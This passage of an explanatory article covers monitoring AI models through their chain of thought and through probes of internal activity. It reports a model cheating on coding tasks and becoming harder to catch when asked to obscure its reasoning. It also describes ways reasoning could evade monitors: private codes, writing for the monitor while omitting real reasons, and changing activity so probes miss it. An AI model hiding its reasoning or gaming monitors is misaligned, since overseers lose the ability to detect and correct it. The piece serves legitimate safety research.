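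Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that a chain of thought must carry some information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this is not enough. A chain written in a private code could carry all the relevant information and still be unreadable to a monitor that didn't know the code. They therefore also tried rewarding a model when a monitor reached the right verdict from the model's reasoning. This targets what an overseer needs more directly, but it requires examples for which researchers already know the right verdict.

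Both methods put pressure on the written reasoning, which the policy of leaving it alone is meant to avoid. But they reward the model for revealing information rather than withholding it. The model could still learn to write for the monitor, producing clear explanations that predict its output but leave out its reasons. Researchers would have to test a model trained this way on kinds of misbehavior that its training didn't cover.

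Just asking a model to be more open doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning harder to monitor on a set of coding tasks, monitors caught less of its cheating. But asking it to make its reasoning easier to monitor didn't help them catch more than usual.

### Reading internal activity

If a model stops writing something down, overseers can look for it in the model's layers. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained on labeled examples to recognize a pattern in a model's internal activity. Researchers might record that activity while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, train a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and then run it on new answers. A probe could in principle detect a motive that never appears in the text. OpenAI has said it is investigating such monitors as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

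A probe that seems to detect dishonesty may have learned to recognize words already in the text, in which case it adds little to reading the text itself. It may also miss kinds of dishonesty that weren't among its training examples. More ambitious methods, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues used to trace how a model planned its rhymes, are still incomplete. And if developers reward a model for not triggering a probe, they could teach it to change the activity the probe measures without changing its behavior, much as penalizing what a model writes can teach it to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it.

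OpenAI sees the two approaches as complementary, since each may catch something the other misses. It suggests that researchers could also use its monitorability tests to compare tools that read internal activity. They could give one monitor only the chain of thought and another the chain plus a probe's output, then see which better predicts what the model does. Even a modest improvement would be useful on the sycophancy test, where written reasoning reveals little.
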